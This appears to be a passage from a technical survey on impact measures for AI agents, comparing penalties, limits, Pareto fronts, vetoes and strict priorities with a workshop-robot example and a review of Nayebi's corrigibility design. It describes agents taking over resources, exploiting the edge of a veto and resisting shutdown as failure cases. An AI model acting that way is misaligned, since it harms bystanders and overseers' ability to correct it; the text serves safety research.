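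Each threshold is the first agent's loss divided by the second agent's gain. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so the first agent returns it once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90. Going second lowers the first agent's reward by 8 more and raises the other's by 8, so that threshold is 1. Here almost any positive coefficient prevents the serious harm, which is the first agent leaving with the key. A floor of −40 on the second agent's reward would also rule this out, without any coefficient.

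But when several agents are involved, caring more about one can hurt another. In a third test, one agent loses 20 whenever another agent walks through its garden. With a coefficient of 1 for the gardener, the acting agent takes a longer path around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it loses 50 by building a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too. A limit on each agent's loss would make the acting agent check the effect on the third agent separately.

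Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and that coefficients to correct for this may be hard to find. With limits, the designer can state each person's tolerance in that person's own units. To choose the tolerances, the designer must still decide what loss for one person is as serious as a given loss for another.

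## Keeping every policy that no other policy beats

A designer who uses penalties or limits has to choose weights or tolerances before the agent acts. The Pareto approach postpones this choice. It treats task reward and the change for each auxiliary goal as separate objectives, discards every policy that another policy dominates, and returns the rest. The remaining policies are *Pareto optimal*, and their scores on all the objectives make up the *Pareto front*.

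To compare whole policies, the designer needs objectives that are totals over time. For each goal, the objective can be the discounted total of the changes the agent causes, as in a constrained decision process, negated so that higher is better. The result is a multi-objective Markov decision process, which has a list of rewards instead of a single reward. As with dominance between single actions, the units of the objectives don't affect which policies remain.

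### Less change, less gain or less loss

The front depends heavily on what the designer counts as better. The table shows which workshop actions remain under three definitions of "better". In the last row, the attainable utilities are those of a person who works in the shop.

| What the designer wants, besides task reward | Actions that remain |
|---|---|
| Less change of any kind | wait, expand, damage, convert |
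| Less gain for the robot | expand, damage, convert |
| Less loss for the person | expand |

If the designer wants less change of any kind, no policy is eliminated. Waiting changes the least, and expanding earns the most. Damage earns less than convert or expand but also changes less. Convert remains only because expanding also affects how tidy the robot can keep the workshop (goal 3). Without that goal, expand would dominate convert because it earns more (1.0 against 0.9), changes goal 1 by less (3 against 4) and changes goal 2 by the same amount.

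If an action is penalized only for increasing the robot's abilities, ruining the saw dominates doing nothing, because neither action increases those abilities and ruining the saw earns 0.7. The method therefore discards the policy of doing nothing and retains the policy of ruining the saw.

If only the person's losses count, the expand policy dominates every other policy, because it has the highest reward and takes nothing from the person. The neighbors lose their electricity, but no goal on the list measures that loss.

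Each definition can be defended. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues quote the view that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding harm to others, so an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. This view favors counting people's losses. A designer who also worries about the robot's power can add the robot's gains as further objectives. If the workshop figures describe both the robot and the person, adding these objectives keeps all four actions.

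### Why the front only postpones the trade-off

Suppose a designer adds up the objectives with a positive weight on each and picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest score,

$$\sum_i w_i V_i(\pi), \qquad w_i > 0 \text{ for every } i.$$

This policy is always on the front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher score. The argument fails if some weights are zero. For example, if the aim is "less gain for the robot" and task reward has no weight, waiting and damage tie for the highest score even though damage dominates waiting.

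The reverse also holds if the agent may randomize. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves this with a separating surface, as in the earlier argument about feasible sets. Here the surface separates the achievable combinations of objective values from those that would beat the undominated policy on every objective, and it gives each objective a nonnegative weight.

In a finite decision process, the weights can all be strictly positive. We can find them by taking an undominated policy's values as minimum requirements and maximizing the sum of the objectives. Any other combination of values that met these requirements would dominate the policy, so none is achievable. If $\lambda_i \ge 0$ is the Lagrange multiplier for requirement $i$, the policy also maximizes the weighted sum with weights $1 + \lambda_i$.

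With randomization, the front therefore contains exactly the policies that are optimal under some positive weighting. Computing it rules out bad options but doesn't determine how much change a unit of task reward is worth. In the workshop, it rules out no actions if the aim is less change of any kind. The next table shows weightings that make each action optimal, with the weight on task reward fixed at 1.

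| Weight on goal 1 | Weight on goal 2 | Weight on goal 3 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | expand |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | convert |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | damage |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | wait |

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that weightings can miss part of the front when agents are not allowed to randomize. The earlier robot could do nothing, make a small change (reward 0.4, impact 0.5) or make a large one (reward 1, impact 1). No weighting selects the small change, although neither alternative dominates it.

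Randomizing removes the small change from the front. A coin flip between doing nothing and making the large change has an expected reward and an expected impact of 0.5 each, so it dominates the small change. Yet someone who wants to avoid the large change would surely prefer the small one to the coin flip. Grand-Clément also notes that a policy that decides partly at random may be hard to explain to the people who have to use it.

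Qiu and colleagues favor a different rule, Tchebycheff scalarization. It measures how far each policy falls short of the best achievable value on each objective, multiplies the shortfalls by weights, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In the example, the best values are a reward of 1 and an impact of 0. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 1 for doing nothing, 0.6 for the small change and 1 for the large one, so the small change is chosen. The rule can reach every undominated policy, including deterministic ones, but someone still has to choose the weights.

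### Planning with goals that are only partly ranked

In the workshop, the designer has a number for every goal. Sometimes people know only that they prefer some outcomes to others. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) shows how to plan with a ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked.

Their example is a gardener, Bob, who has a robot bee with a limited battery. Bob distinguishes four outcomes:

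- $p_1$: the bee pollinates tulips first, then at least one other kind of flower.
- $p_2$: it pollinates two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids.
- $p_3$: it pollinates only tulips.
- $p_4$: it pollinates only daisies, only orchids, or nothing.

Bob likes $p_1$ best and $p_4$ least, and does not rank $p_2$ against $p_3$.

The planner writes each outcome as a logical formula about the order of events. It turns each formula into a machine that reads events one by one and tracks whether the formula is true so far. Running these machines side by side gives one larger machine, the *preference automaton*. The planner groups the automaton's states by the most preferred outcomes they satisfy and draws arrows from less preferred groups to more preferred ones. Two groups are incomparable if no path of arrows connects them.

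Bob ranks outcomes, but the planner has to compare policies. A policy gives each outcome a probability, because rain may prevent pollination and a bird may force the bee to hide. Rahmani and colleagues consider three ways to extend the ranking to policies, each using a list of sets of outcomes. One policy dominates another if it is at least as likely to end in each set on the list and more likely to end in at least one.

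| Order | Sets on the list | In the garden |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | for each outcome, all those at least as good | $\{p_1\}$, $\{p_1,p_2\}$, $\{p_1,p_3\}$ |
| Weak* | for each outcome, all except that one and any worse | $\{p_1,p_2\}$, $\{p_1,p_3\}$, $\{p_1,p_2,p_3\}$ |
| Strong | every set that contains everything better than its members | all four of the sets above |

(The table leaves out the empty set and the set of all outcomes, since every policy has the same probability of ending in them.)

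The three orders agree when the outcomes are completely ranked, but they can contradict each other when some outcomes are not ranked against each other. Suppose a risky policy leads to $p_1$ or $p_4$ with equal probability, and a cautious one leads to $p_2$ or $p_3$ with equal probability. Under the weak order, the risky policy dominates because it is more likely to reach $p_1$ and the two tie on the other sets. Under the weak* order, the cautious policy dominates because it never ends in $p_4$. Under the strong order, neither dominates. Rahmani and colleagues give a similar example.

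So extending a partial ordering from outcomes to policies involves a decision about risk, even before anyone compares $p_2$ with $p_3$. If the worst outcome were a takeover by the agent, the weak* or strong order would be better than the weak one, which, for a ranking like Bob's, doesn't depend on how likely the worst outcome is.

The last step combines the garden and the automaton into one decision process, whose states record both the current situation and what the bee has achieved. The probability of ending in each set on the list becomes a separate objective. Rahmani and colleagues prove that every policy on the Pareto front of this process is undominated under the chosen order. Any existing method for multi-objective problems can find such policies.

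In their case study, the bee can fly for 12 steps. The garden has 10,460 states and the combined process has 36,649. For each of the three orders, the researchers drew 1,000 random weightings and computed the best policy for each weighting. For any order, none of its 1,000 policies dominated another. The theory predicts this for positive weights, so the result mainly confirms that the software works.

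The policies themselves differ enormously. These are some results under the weak order, with weights listed for $\{p_1\}$, $\{p_1,p_2\}$ and $\{p_1,p_3\}$ in turn.

| Weights | Bee's movement | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.141, 0.541, 0.318 | reliable | 0.068 | 0.806 | 0.119 | 0.007 |
| 0.428, 0.223, 0.349 | reliable | 0.239 | 0.011 | 0.741 | 0.009 |
| equal | reliable | 0.241 | 0.053 | 0.699 | 0.007 |
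| equal | unreliable | 0.008 | 0.821 | 0.120 | 0.051 |

Bob never said whether $p_2$ is better than $p_3$, yet the probability of $p_2$ is 81% under one random weighting and 1% under another. Equal weights aren't neutral either. They favor $p_3$ when the bee moves reliably, because it can reach the tulips in seven steps and then still try for $p_1$, but they favor $p_2$ when the bee reaches the intended cell only 70% of the time.

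### Finding the front by solving constrained problems

Trying many weightings gives only a sample of the front. Röpke and colleagues developed an algorithm, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), that searches the front systematically and also works for deterministic policies. It solves a series of problems with a single objective and minimum requirements:

1. Maximize each objective separately, then minimize each one. The results define a box that contains the whole front.
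2. Pick a point in the box that might still have an undiscovered undominated policy above it.
3. Look for a policy that beats this point on every objective by at least a tolerance $\tau$. One way is to treat the point's values plus $\tau$ as minimum requirements and maximize the sum of the objectives.
4. If there is such a policy, add it to the front and rule out the region it dominates, along with the region that would dominate it. If there is none, rule out the region above the point.
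5. Repeat until every remaining undominated policy must be within $\tau$ of one already found.

If the range of objective $j$ is $k_j$ times the tolerance, rounded up, IPRO needs at most

$$\prod_j k_j - \prod_j (k_j - 1)$$

rounds. With $k_j = 10$ throughout, this is 19 for two objectives and 3,439 for four, the number in the workshop. The default in *Conservative Agency* was 30 auxiliary goals, which together with task reward would make 31 objectives and raise the bound to about $10^{31}$. These are worst cases, but they suggest that a designer should keep the list of goals short. A longer list also makes it rarer for one policy to dominate another.

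Röpke and colleagues tested IPRO with three different learning algorithms. In a game where a submarine trades treasure against fuel, two of the three versions found the full front in every run, while methods based on weightings missed parts of it. In a mining task designed to suit weightings, those methods came slightly closer than IPRO to the full front. IPRO often needed more experience than its competitors because it learns one policy at a time.

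With impact measures, the first step is dangerous because each objective is the negative of a change, so minimizing it means learning the most disruptive policy for that goal. A designer should run this step only in a simulator.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) gives a faster method for cases where the designer has an exact model and the agent may randomize. In these cases, the front lies on the surface of a shape with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. The policies at neighboring corners almost always differ in just one state, so the algorithm finds one corner and then moves from neighbor to neighbor. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) establishes a similar structure for long-run averages.

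### Choosing from the front

The workshop robot has four undominated actions but can take only one. If it picks one at random, it takes over the electricity a quarter of the time and ruins the saw another quarter. A random choice among undominated actions may also itself be dominated. For example, flipping a coin between waiting and converting gives an expected reward of 0.45, with expected changes of 2 for goal 1 and 1.5 for goal 2. Ruining the saw two times out of three and otherwise waiting dominates the coin flip, because it gives an expected reward of about 0.47, with an expected change of 2 for goal 1 and none for goal 2.

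The robot could instead wait unless some action dominates waiting. This default seems safer, but what it allows depends on which changes count. When the objectives are the sizes of the changes, an action dominates waiting only if it earns a reward and changes nothing, so the default is equivalent to a limit of zero change for every goal. When only the robot's gains count, it allows the robot to ruin the saw, and when only the person's losses count, it allows the robot to take the electricity.

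The designer can also choose a policy with a scoring rule. Luo and Pappas prove that any rule whose score improves whenever one objective improves and none gets worse will select an undominated policy. Maximizing the worst objective doesn't quite meet this condition, because the score can stay the same when one objective improves. Grand-Clément shows that at least one of the policies it selects is undominated, but others may not be. All these rules require the designer to compare objectives, which keeping the whole front was supposed to avoid.

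The approach is most useful when a person makes the choice. In the workshop, the person can see that switching from damage to expand adds 0.3 to the reward but changes goals 2 and 3 by 3 each. They can also see that no action earns a reward without changing something, which might prompt them to look for a fifth option. This is more informative than a single recommendation from a penalty whose weight someone had to guess.

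Postponing also helps when preferences are unknown during planning or likely to change. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the case where the weights become known only after planning, so the planner looks for a set of policies that covers every possible weighting. Li and colleagues note that once the front is available, a person whose preferences change only has to pick a different policy from it. They can choose a whole policy in advance, so they don't have to be present at every step. But they need a new front if the environment changes, as when the bee's movement becomes unreliable.

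The person sees only the objectives, though. A list of changes in attainable utility doesn't show that the robot is stealing the neighbors' electricity, so they also need a description of what each policy does. They may also find the choice no easier than the designer did. Rahmani and colleagues give two reasons why a ranking may have gaps: people have too little time or information to complete it, or the outcomes have no common basis for comparison. Waiting can help when information is missing, but if there is no common basis, it only changes who has to decide.

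An agent that must act alone needs a rule for choosing from the front. *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Incomplete Preferences over Reachability Objectives* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) considers an agent that has lost contact with its server and has only an incomplete ranking of outcomes. The agent never lets the best outcomes it can guarantee get worse, and it looks for chances to improve them. Suppose one action is certain to lead to outcome $A$, and another is certain to lead to either $B$ or $C$, both better than $A$. The agent can take the second action even if nobody has ranked $B$ against $C$.

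This rule works without weights because every possible result of the second action is better than $A$. It allows swapping one outcome for an incomparable one, so it doesn't prevent trades like stripping the metal press to improve the saw.

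## Vetoes and strict priorities

A veto removes an action from the agent's options instead of penalizing it. It needs only the direction of each change in attainable utility, so a designer can define it directly from a partial ordering. Two very different rules are called vetoes. A *dominance veto* blocks an action only when at least one attainable utility moves in the forbidden direction and none moves the other way. A *single-goal veto* blocks an action when the attainable utility of any one goal moves in the forbidden direction, whatever happens to the others.

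The table shows what each rule blocks in the workshop and which of the remaining actions earns the most.

| Forbidden change | Dominance veto blocks | Robot then picks | Single-goal veto blocks | Robot then picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gains | expand | convert | expand, convert | damage |
| losses | damage | expand | damage, convert | expand |
| both | expand, damage | convert | expand, damage, convert | wait |

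A dominance veto on gains stops the robot from taking over the neighbor's electricity, so the robot strips the metal press instead. This improves its ability to make wooden parts by 4, more than the takeover would have. The veto doesn't apply to stripping the press because the robot gets worse at making metal parts, and even a much smaller loss would have been enough to avoid the veto. A single-goal veto on any change is the same as a limit of zero for every goal, so the robot can only wait.

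Adding goals to the list makes a dominance veto weaker and a single-goal veto stricter. If the list contains every possible goal, no state ranks above another, so a dominance veto blocks nothing, while a single-goal veto blocks every action that leaves the robot in a different state from waiting. If each of 30 goals were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of all 30 rising or falling together would be about 1 in 500 million. Real goals are correlated, so they move together far more often, but a designer who relies on a dominance veto still has a reason to keep the list short.

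### Quotas and cycles

A quota is a compromise that blocks an action when it causes a change in the prohibited direction for at least $k$ of the $n$ goals. If every goal registers some change, $k=1$ gives the single-goal veto and $k=n$ gives the dominance veto. If some goals are unaffected, $k=n$ may no longer match the dominance veto. For example, a dominance veto on losses blocks the robot from ruining the saw, but a quota of two doesn't, because only goal 1 registers a loss.

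Like the majority comparisons of shuffled goals, a quota can also rank options in a circle. Suppose the robot can arrange the workshop in three ways, with these attainable utilities:

| Layout | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A is better than B for two of the three goals, B is better than C for two, and C is better than A for two. If the rule blocks any switch that is worse for at least two goals, the robot cannot switch directly from A to B. But it can still reach B by switching from A to C and then from C to B, because each of those switches is worse for only one goal.

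A higher quota can prevent this. In a cycle of $m$ options, each goal can support at most $m-1$ of the $m$ comparisons, so all the goals together supply at most $n(m-1)$ votes. Every comparison needs $k$ votes, so no cycle is possible if

$$k > \frac{n(m-1)}{m}.$$

With 30 goals and four options, a quota of 23 is enough to avoid cycles. With 30 or more options, the quota has to be 30, so a single goal can block any ranking that conflicts with it. Blair and Pollak (1982) prove a more general result for rules that avoid cycles and meet the standard conditions of social choice theory. When there are more options than voters, some voter can veto at least a certain share of pairwise decisions, and that share approaches 100% as the number of options grows.

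### Why transitive rankings give vetoes to a group

Social choice theory studies rules that combine several people's rankings into one. Its best-known result, Kenneth Arrow's theorem, concerns collective rankings that are complete. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, asks what happens if the collective ranking may leave pairs unranked. The setting has at least three options and a finite number of voters, each with a complete and transitive ranking in which ties can occur. The rule has to meet four conditions:

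- **Unlimited domain.** It gives a result for every possible combination of the voters' rankings.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every voter strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, the collective ranking puts $x$ above $y$.
- **Independence.** How the collective ranks $x$ against $y$ depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- **Transitivity.** If $x$ ranks at least as high as $y$, and $y$ at least as high as $z$, then $x$ ranks at least as high as $z$.

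Weymark proves that exactly one group of voters, an oligarchy, then governs the ranking. If all its members strictly prefer $x$ to $y$, then $x$ ranks above $y$. If any member strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, then either $x$ ranks above $y$ or the pair is unranked. Two members with opposite strict preferences therefore leave the pair unranked.

Consider the smallest group whose unanimous preference always prevails. Such a group exists because the set of all voters qualifies by weak Pareto. Suppose a member prefers $x$ to $y$, yet the collective ranks $y$ at least as high as $x$. By independence, we can place a third option $w$ anywhere in the voters' rankings without affecting how the collective ranks $x$ against $y$. Let the members who prefer $x$ to $y$ put $w$ between the two, let the other members put $w$ below both, and let everyone outside the group put $w$ above both. The whole group now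 prefers $x$ to $w$, so the collective ranks $x$ above $w$ and, by transitivity, $y$ above $w$. But the only voters who prefer $y$ to $w$ are the members who did not prefer $x$ to $y$, so they prevail on this pair against everyone else's opposition. A standard lemma shows that such a group prevails on all pairs, which contradicts the choice of the smallest group.

Gibbard proved an earlier, related theorem in 1969 but published it much later, in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014). He requires a complete ranking but lets ties be intransitive. A group again governs, but a disagreement between two members produces a tie instead of a gap in the ranking. Gibbard calls this arrangement a "liberum veto oligarchy". If ties must also be transitive, the group has only one member, the dictator of Arrow's theorem.

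Suppose the auxiliary goals are the voters and the agent's actions are the options. Weymark shows that dominance is the only rule left if the rule must also treat all voters alike and rank $x$ above $y$ whenever somebody prefers $x$ and nobody prefers $y$. Dominance is therefore the only transitive ranking available to a designer who refuses to compare the sizes of changes or to favor any goal. A quota of two out of three treats all goals alike but differs from dominance, so it must violate transitivity in some cases.

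The designer can get a more complete ranking by letting fewer goals count. Converting the press is a gain in power if only goal 1 counts and a loss if only goal 2 counts. If both goals belong to the group, the change is unranked.

Relaxing the conditions doesn't easily remove the vetoes. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) proves that with four or more options, a transitive rule still gives some voters a veto under a weaker form of independence. *Arrovian juntas* extends the oligarchy result to voters whose rankings are incomplete, which would cover an auxiliary goal that is only partly specified.

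The analogy between goals and voters is loose. Voters submit rankings, but attainable utilities are numbers, and AUP and POWER use their sizes. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to AUP and POWER, though they need units for the same reason. The theorem also requires a rule that can handle every combination of rankings. In a real workshop the goals often rise and fall together, so the combinations that produce cycles might never come up. A dictator is also less objectionable among goals than among voters, because letting one goal decide wrongs no one unless each goal stands for a person.

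An impact measure may not need a ranking of all the options. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, attributes Arrow's result mainly to combining independence with *fixity*, the requirement that a single ranking determine the choice whatever options are available. A veto compares each action only with the baseline, so at a single step it doesn't matter whether the other comparisons are transitive. Transitivity matters over several steps because the baseline moves, as the example of the robot that reached layout B through C shows.

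### Enforcing a veto during learning

The most direct way to enforce a veto is to prevent the agent from taking the vetoed action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) compares three ways to do this, which affect learning differently.

| Method | What happens to a forbidden action | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | the agent cannot select it | the agent explores only permitted actions |
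| Replacement | the system executes a random permitted action or a fixed fallback | the agent tries random actions, or the fallback, more often |
| Projection | the system executes the closest permitted action | the agent tries actions at the edge of the permitted set more often |

With masking, the Q-value update must also use the best *permitted* action in the next state. Otherwise the agent would value states for actions it can never take there. Masking works badly if the designer can verify only one or two actions per state, because the agent has too few actions to compare. With replacement, doing nothing is the obvious fallback for an impact veto, but a robot that often proposes forbidden actions would then spend much of its training waiting.

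Krasowski and colleagues tested these methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and all the methods kept the agent safe. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and training improved when the agent also received a penalty each time the safety check intervened. But the safety guarantee requires a model that covers everything relevant to safety. A veto based on attainable utilities usually has to rely on learned estimates, which are poor early in training, so it would not have the same guarantee.

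A designer can instead leave the action available and attach a large fixed cost to it. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large this cost must be in a deterministic world. They assume that after an unsafe choice, a violation follows within $H$ steps, and that the agent then loses $C$ at every step forever. Before the violation it can earn at most $r_{\max}$ per step, while a safe choice guarantees at least $r_{\min}$ per step. The safe choice is always better if

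$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 0.11 per step is enough when the violation comes within 10 steps. If the violation can take 500 steps, the penalty has to exceed 151 per step. The designer therefore has to set much larger penalties for slow harms, and has to know how slow they can be.

If the penalty for an unsafe outcome is too small, the agent may even seek that outcome. In an example from *ROSARL* (2023), an agent loses reward on every step until it finishes. With a penalty of 1 for the unsafe end state, its best policy is to go straight there to avoid losing more reward. It takes the safe route only if the penalty exceeds 2.

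Fixed penalties also change how the agent learns what is forbidden. Thomas and colleagues point out that an agent without a model typically has to commit violations before it learns to avoid them. Their agent uses a learned model to predict violations a few steps ahead. In several simulated robot tasks, it committed fewer violations than the alternatives while earning competitive rewards.

The agent can also refer a doubtful action to a person, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, but it then has to learn when to ask. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) trained an agent and a simulated overseer together, with a penalty for each interaction. In a gridworld with lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and to act alone elsewhere, and it reached its goal without a violation. The overseer could step in only when the agent asked, so safety depended on the agent learning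 when to ask.

As with a tolerance, a veto gives the agent no reason to stay well inside the permitted set, however the designer enforces it. Suppose the robot can choose how much of the neighbor's electricity to take, and earns more the more it takes. If the veto starts at a gain of 3 for any goal, the robot will take as much as it can while keeping every gain just under 3. A small error in estimated impact is then enough to put it over the limit. The error is also likely to be an underestimate, because a search for the most profitable permitted action tends to find actions that have more impact than the agent estimated. Projection makes this worse by concentrating the agent's experience at the edge of the permitted set. The extra penalty in the tests by Krasowski and colleagues gives the agent a reason to stay away from the edge, but the designer has to choose the penalty's size.

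### Strict priority

A veto doesn't distinguish between the actions it permits, but strict priority does. The agent does as well as it can on the most important objective and uses each later objective only to break ties that remain. Mathematicians call this a *lexicographic* ordering, because dictionaries sort words by their first letter and use the second only when the first letters match. Applied directly to the auxiliary goals, it gives a complete and transitive ranking in which goal 1 is a dictator, as Arrow's theorem requires, because goal 1 settles every pair that it doesn't rank as equal.

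If the objectives can vary continuously, no single number can represent a strict priority between them. Suppose safety and reward can each take any value between 0 and 1, and safety comes first. A score that respected this ordering would need a separate interval for each level of safety, to leave room for the different rewards at that level. Each interval would contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are more levels of safety than rational numbers.

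Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, describe when an agent should have preferences of this kind. Their "Safety First" axiom covers an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. Together with the usual axioms of rational choice, it implies that the agent compares options by their probability of safety and considers reward only when these probabilities are equal. Under strict priority, with enough discounting, there is always a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, whereas an agent with a constrained objective may have to randomize, like the robot that took over the electricity two times in three. But an agent with strict priorities will give up any amount of reward to reduce the risk by one part in a trillion. Shakerinava and colleagues say that strict priority is appropriate only when objectives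 cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

Giving low impact strict priority over the task makes the workshop robot wait, because only waiting has an AUP penalty of 0. The usual remedy is to allow actions that score slightly below the best. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a simple version. The agent goes through its objectives in order and, for each one, discards every action that scores more than a tolerance $\delta$ below the best remaining action. For the last objective, it ignores the tolerance and keeps only the best.

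The unscaled AUP penalties in the workshop are 3 for damage, 7 for convert and 9 for expand. The robot waits if the tolerance is below 3, ruins the saw if it is at least 3 but below 7, strips the press if it is at least 7 but below 9, and takes the electricity if it is 9 or more. The priority order is the same each time, so the tolerance alone determines what the robot does.

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy with strict priorities by calculating how a small change to the policy would affect each objective. It then makes the change closest to the best one for the least important objective, as long as that change doesn't noticeably worsen any other objective. When the objectives conflict, sometimes no change meets this condition, and training stalls. The method then drops objectives, starting with the least important, until some change works. It outperformed two earlier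 methods in a simulated navigation task.

### Nayebi's five ranked components

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses strict priority to design an agent that lets people correct it and shut it down. In the basic model, an assistant has one action it could take. It can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off, and it can also send a message. Its score has five components, listed here from the highest priority to the lowest:

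1. **Deference.** The assistant gets +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access.** It loses points for any change in the expected probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gets +1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It loses the average absolute change in a list of auxiliary values, each between 0 and 1.
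5. **Task.** It gets the ordinary task utility, which lies between $-B$ and $B$.

The fourth component adapts AUP to an assistant that cannot observe the whole state, by comparing expected values under the assistant's beliefs. The component's no-op leaves the world unchanged, so the penalty also counts changes that would have happened anyway.

The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of the five components, $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, with $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5 > 0$. A sum is a single number, so it can imitate strict priority only under special conditions, which Nayebi calls weight gaps:

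$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5.$$

The second gap is the easiest to interpret. A lie lowers the third component from +1 to −1, a loss of $2\alpha_3$. Lying can add at most $\alpha_4$ from lower impact and $2B\alpha_5$ from the task. Dividing the loss and the maximum gain by two gives the two sides of the condition. The first gap has the same interpretation for acting without approval.

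In the third gap, $|c_{\min}|$ must be the smallest impact penalty above zero, so that even this penalty outweighs any gain in task utility. If we divide the workshop's attainable utilities by 10 to fit the required range, the smallest penalty is 0.1, for ruining the saw. With $B = 1$ and $\alpha_5 = 1$, $\alpha_4$ must exceed 20, and the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all three gaps. If the smallest penalty were 0.001, $\alpha_4$ would have to exceed 2,000. If penalties could be arbitrarily small, no finite weights would work.

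Nayebi's Theorem 1 covers a single round with exact components. Given the weight gaps, every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth and has an impact penalty of zero. It pursues the task only after meeting these conditions. Since the assistant always waits, the low-impact component affects only which true message it sends. The proof also assumes that some message reduces the penalty to zero, which may be impossible if the approved action has side effects.

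Waiting for approval doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi shows this with the example of an overseer who approves everything, including a harmful action. The expected task utility is at least zero if the overseer always refuses when shutdown has the higher expected utility, and if shutdown itself isn't harmful on average.

If the robot can also propose to do nothing, as the assistant can in Nayebi's version with several rounds, the third gap would lead it to ask for permission to wait instead of proposing useful work. This is because every useful action in the workshop has some measured impact, and any impact outweighs the task.

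Theorem 3 extends the result to several rounds, to learned components with errors, and to assistants that create copies with the same five components. It bounds the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or has a measurable impact. The bound is proportional to the errors in learning and planning, but it contains the factor $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}$ for $T$ rounds. With $\gamma = 0.3$ and ten rounds, this factor is about 73,000, so the bound is useful only if the errors are tiny.

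The discount factor matters even more because the theorem requires the immediate loss from a violation to exceed anything the assistant could gain from it in all later rounds. Raising the weights also raises the possible gains and losses in later rounds, so weights alone can meet this requirement only when $\gamma$ is below 1/2, and the limit is lower if the smallest impact penalty is small. For higher values of $\gamma$, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. But clipping every round to the same range also shrinks the immediate loss from a violation. At $\gamma = 0.996$, later rounds together count 249 times as much as the current one, and it is hard to see how clipping would make up for that.

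The theorem's guarantee of benefit to people is weaker still. It requires the expected task utility in every round without a violation to be at least $B$. Since $B$ is also the maximum, the bound allows no error in any of those rounds.

Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these conditions. The proof builds an agent that runs an arbitrary program and violates them only if the program finishes. A checker that worked for every agent could then tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. This rules out a universal test for agents that someone has tampered with, but a designer may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe. For a limited number of steps, Nayebi proposes a test based on sampled runs. It passes an agent if the estimated rate of violations is below a quarter, so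 it can miss rare violations.

The ranking of the five components doesn't determine how to measure each one. Nayebi's low-impact component gives every auxiliary value the same weight, so expanding counts as a bigger impact than converting the press. If goal 1 had more than three times the weight of each other goal, converting would be the bigger impact.

If a designer avoids these weights by using dominance inside the component and letting task reward decide between unranked pairs, the preferences can form a cycle. In the workshop, if smaller gains in power come first, waiting beats expanding because expanding dominates it in power. Expanding beats converting because the two are unranked and expanding earns a reward of 1.0 against 0.9. Converting beats waiting because these are also unranked and converting earns 0.9 against 0. Each option loses to another, so the rule gives the robot no best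 choice.

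## What goes unpenalized when changes are incomparable

A designer can keep trade-offs between goals out of the impact measure by not penalizing actions that increase the robot's ability to achieve some goals and reduce its ability to achieve others. This *dominance-only penalty* applies the usual AUP penalty to all other actions. Every action still gets a score, so the robot's preferences cannot form a cycle, whereas they can when the ordering has strict priority over the task.

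With $\lambda = 1$ and a scale of 15, expanding scores 0.40 and ruining the saw scores 0.50, the same as under AUP. Converting the press keeps its full reward of 0.90 because the 7 units of change that AUP would have penalized incur no penalty here, so the robot converts the press.

### How often all the goals agree

Suppose an action changes $n$ attainable utilities, and each is equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. The chance that all of them rise is $(1/2)^n$, and so is the chance that all of them fall. The chance that they agree is therefore

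$$2 \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{1-n}.$$

This is 25% for three goals and about 0.2% for ten.

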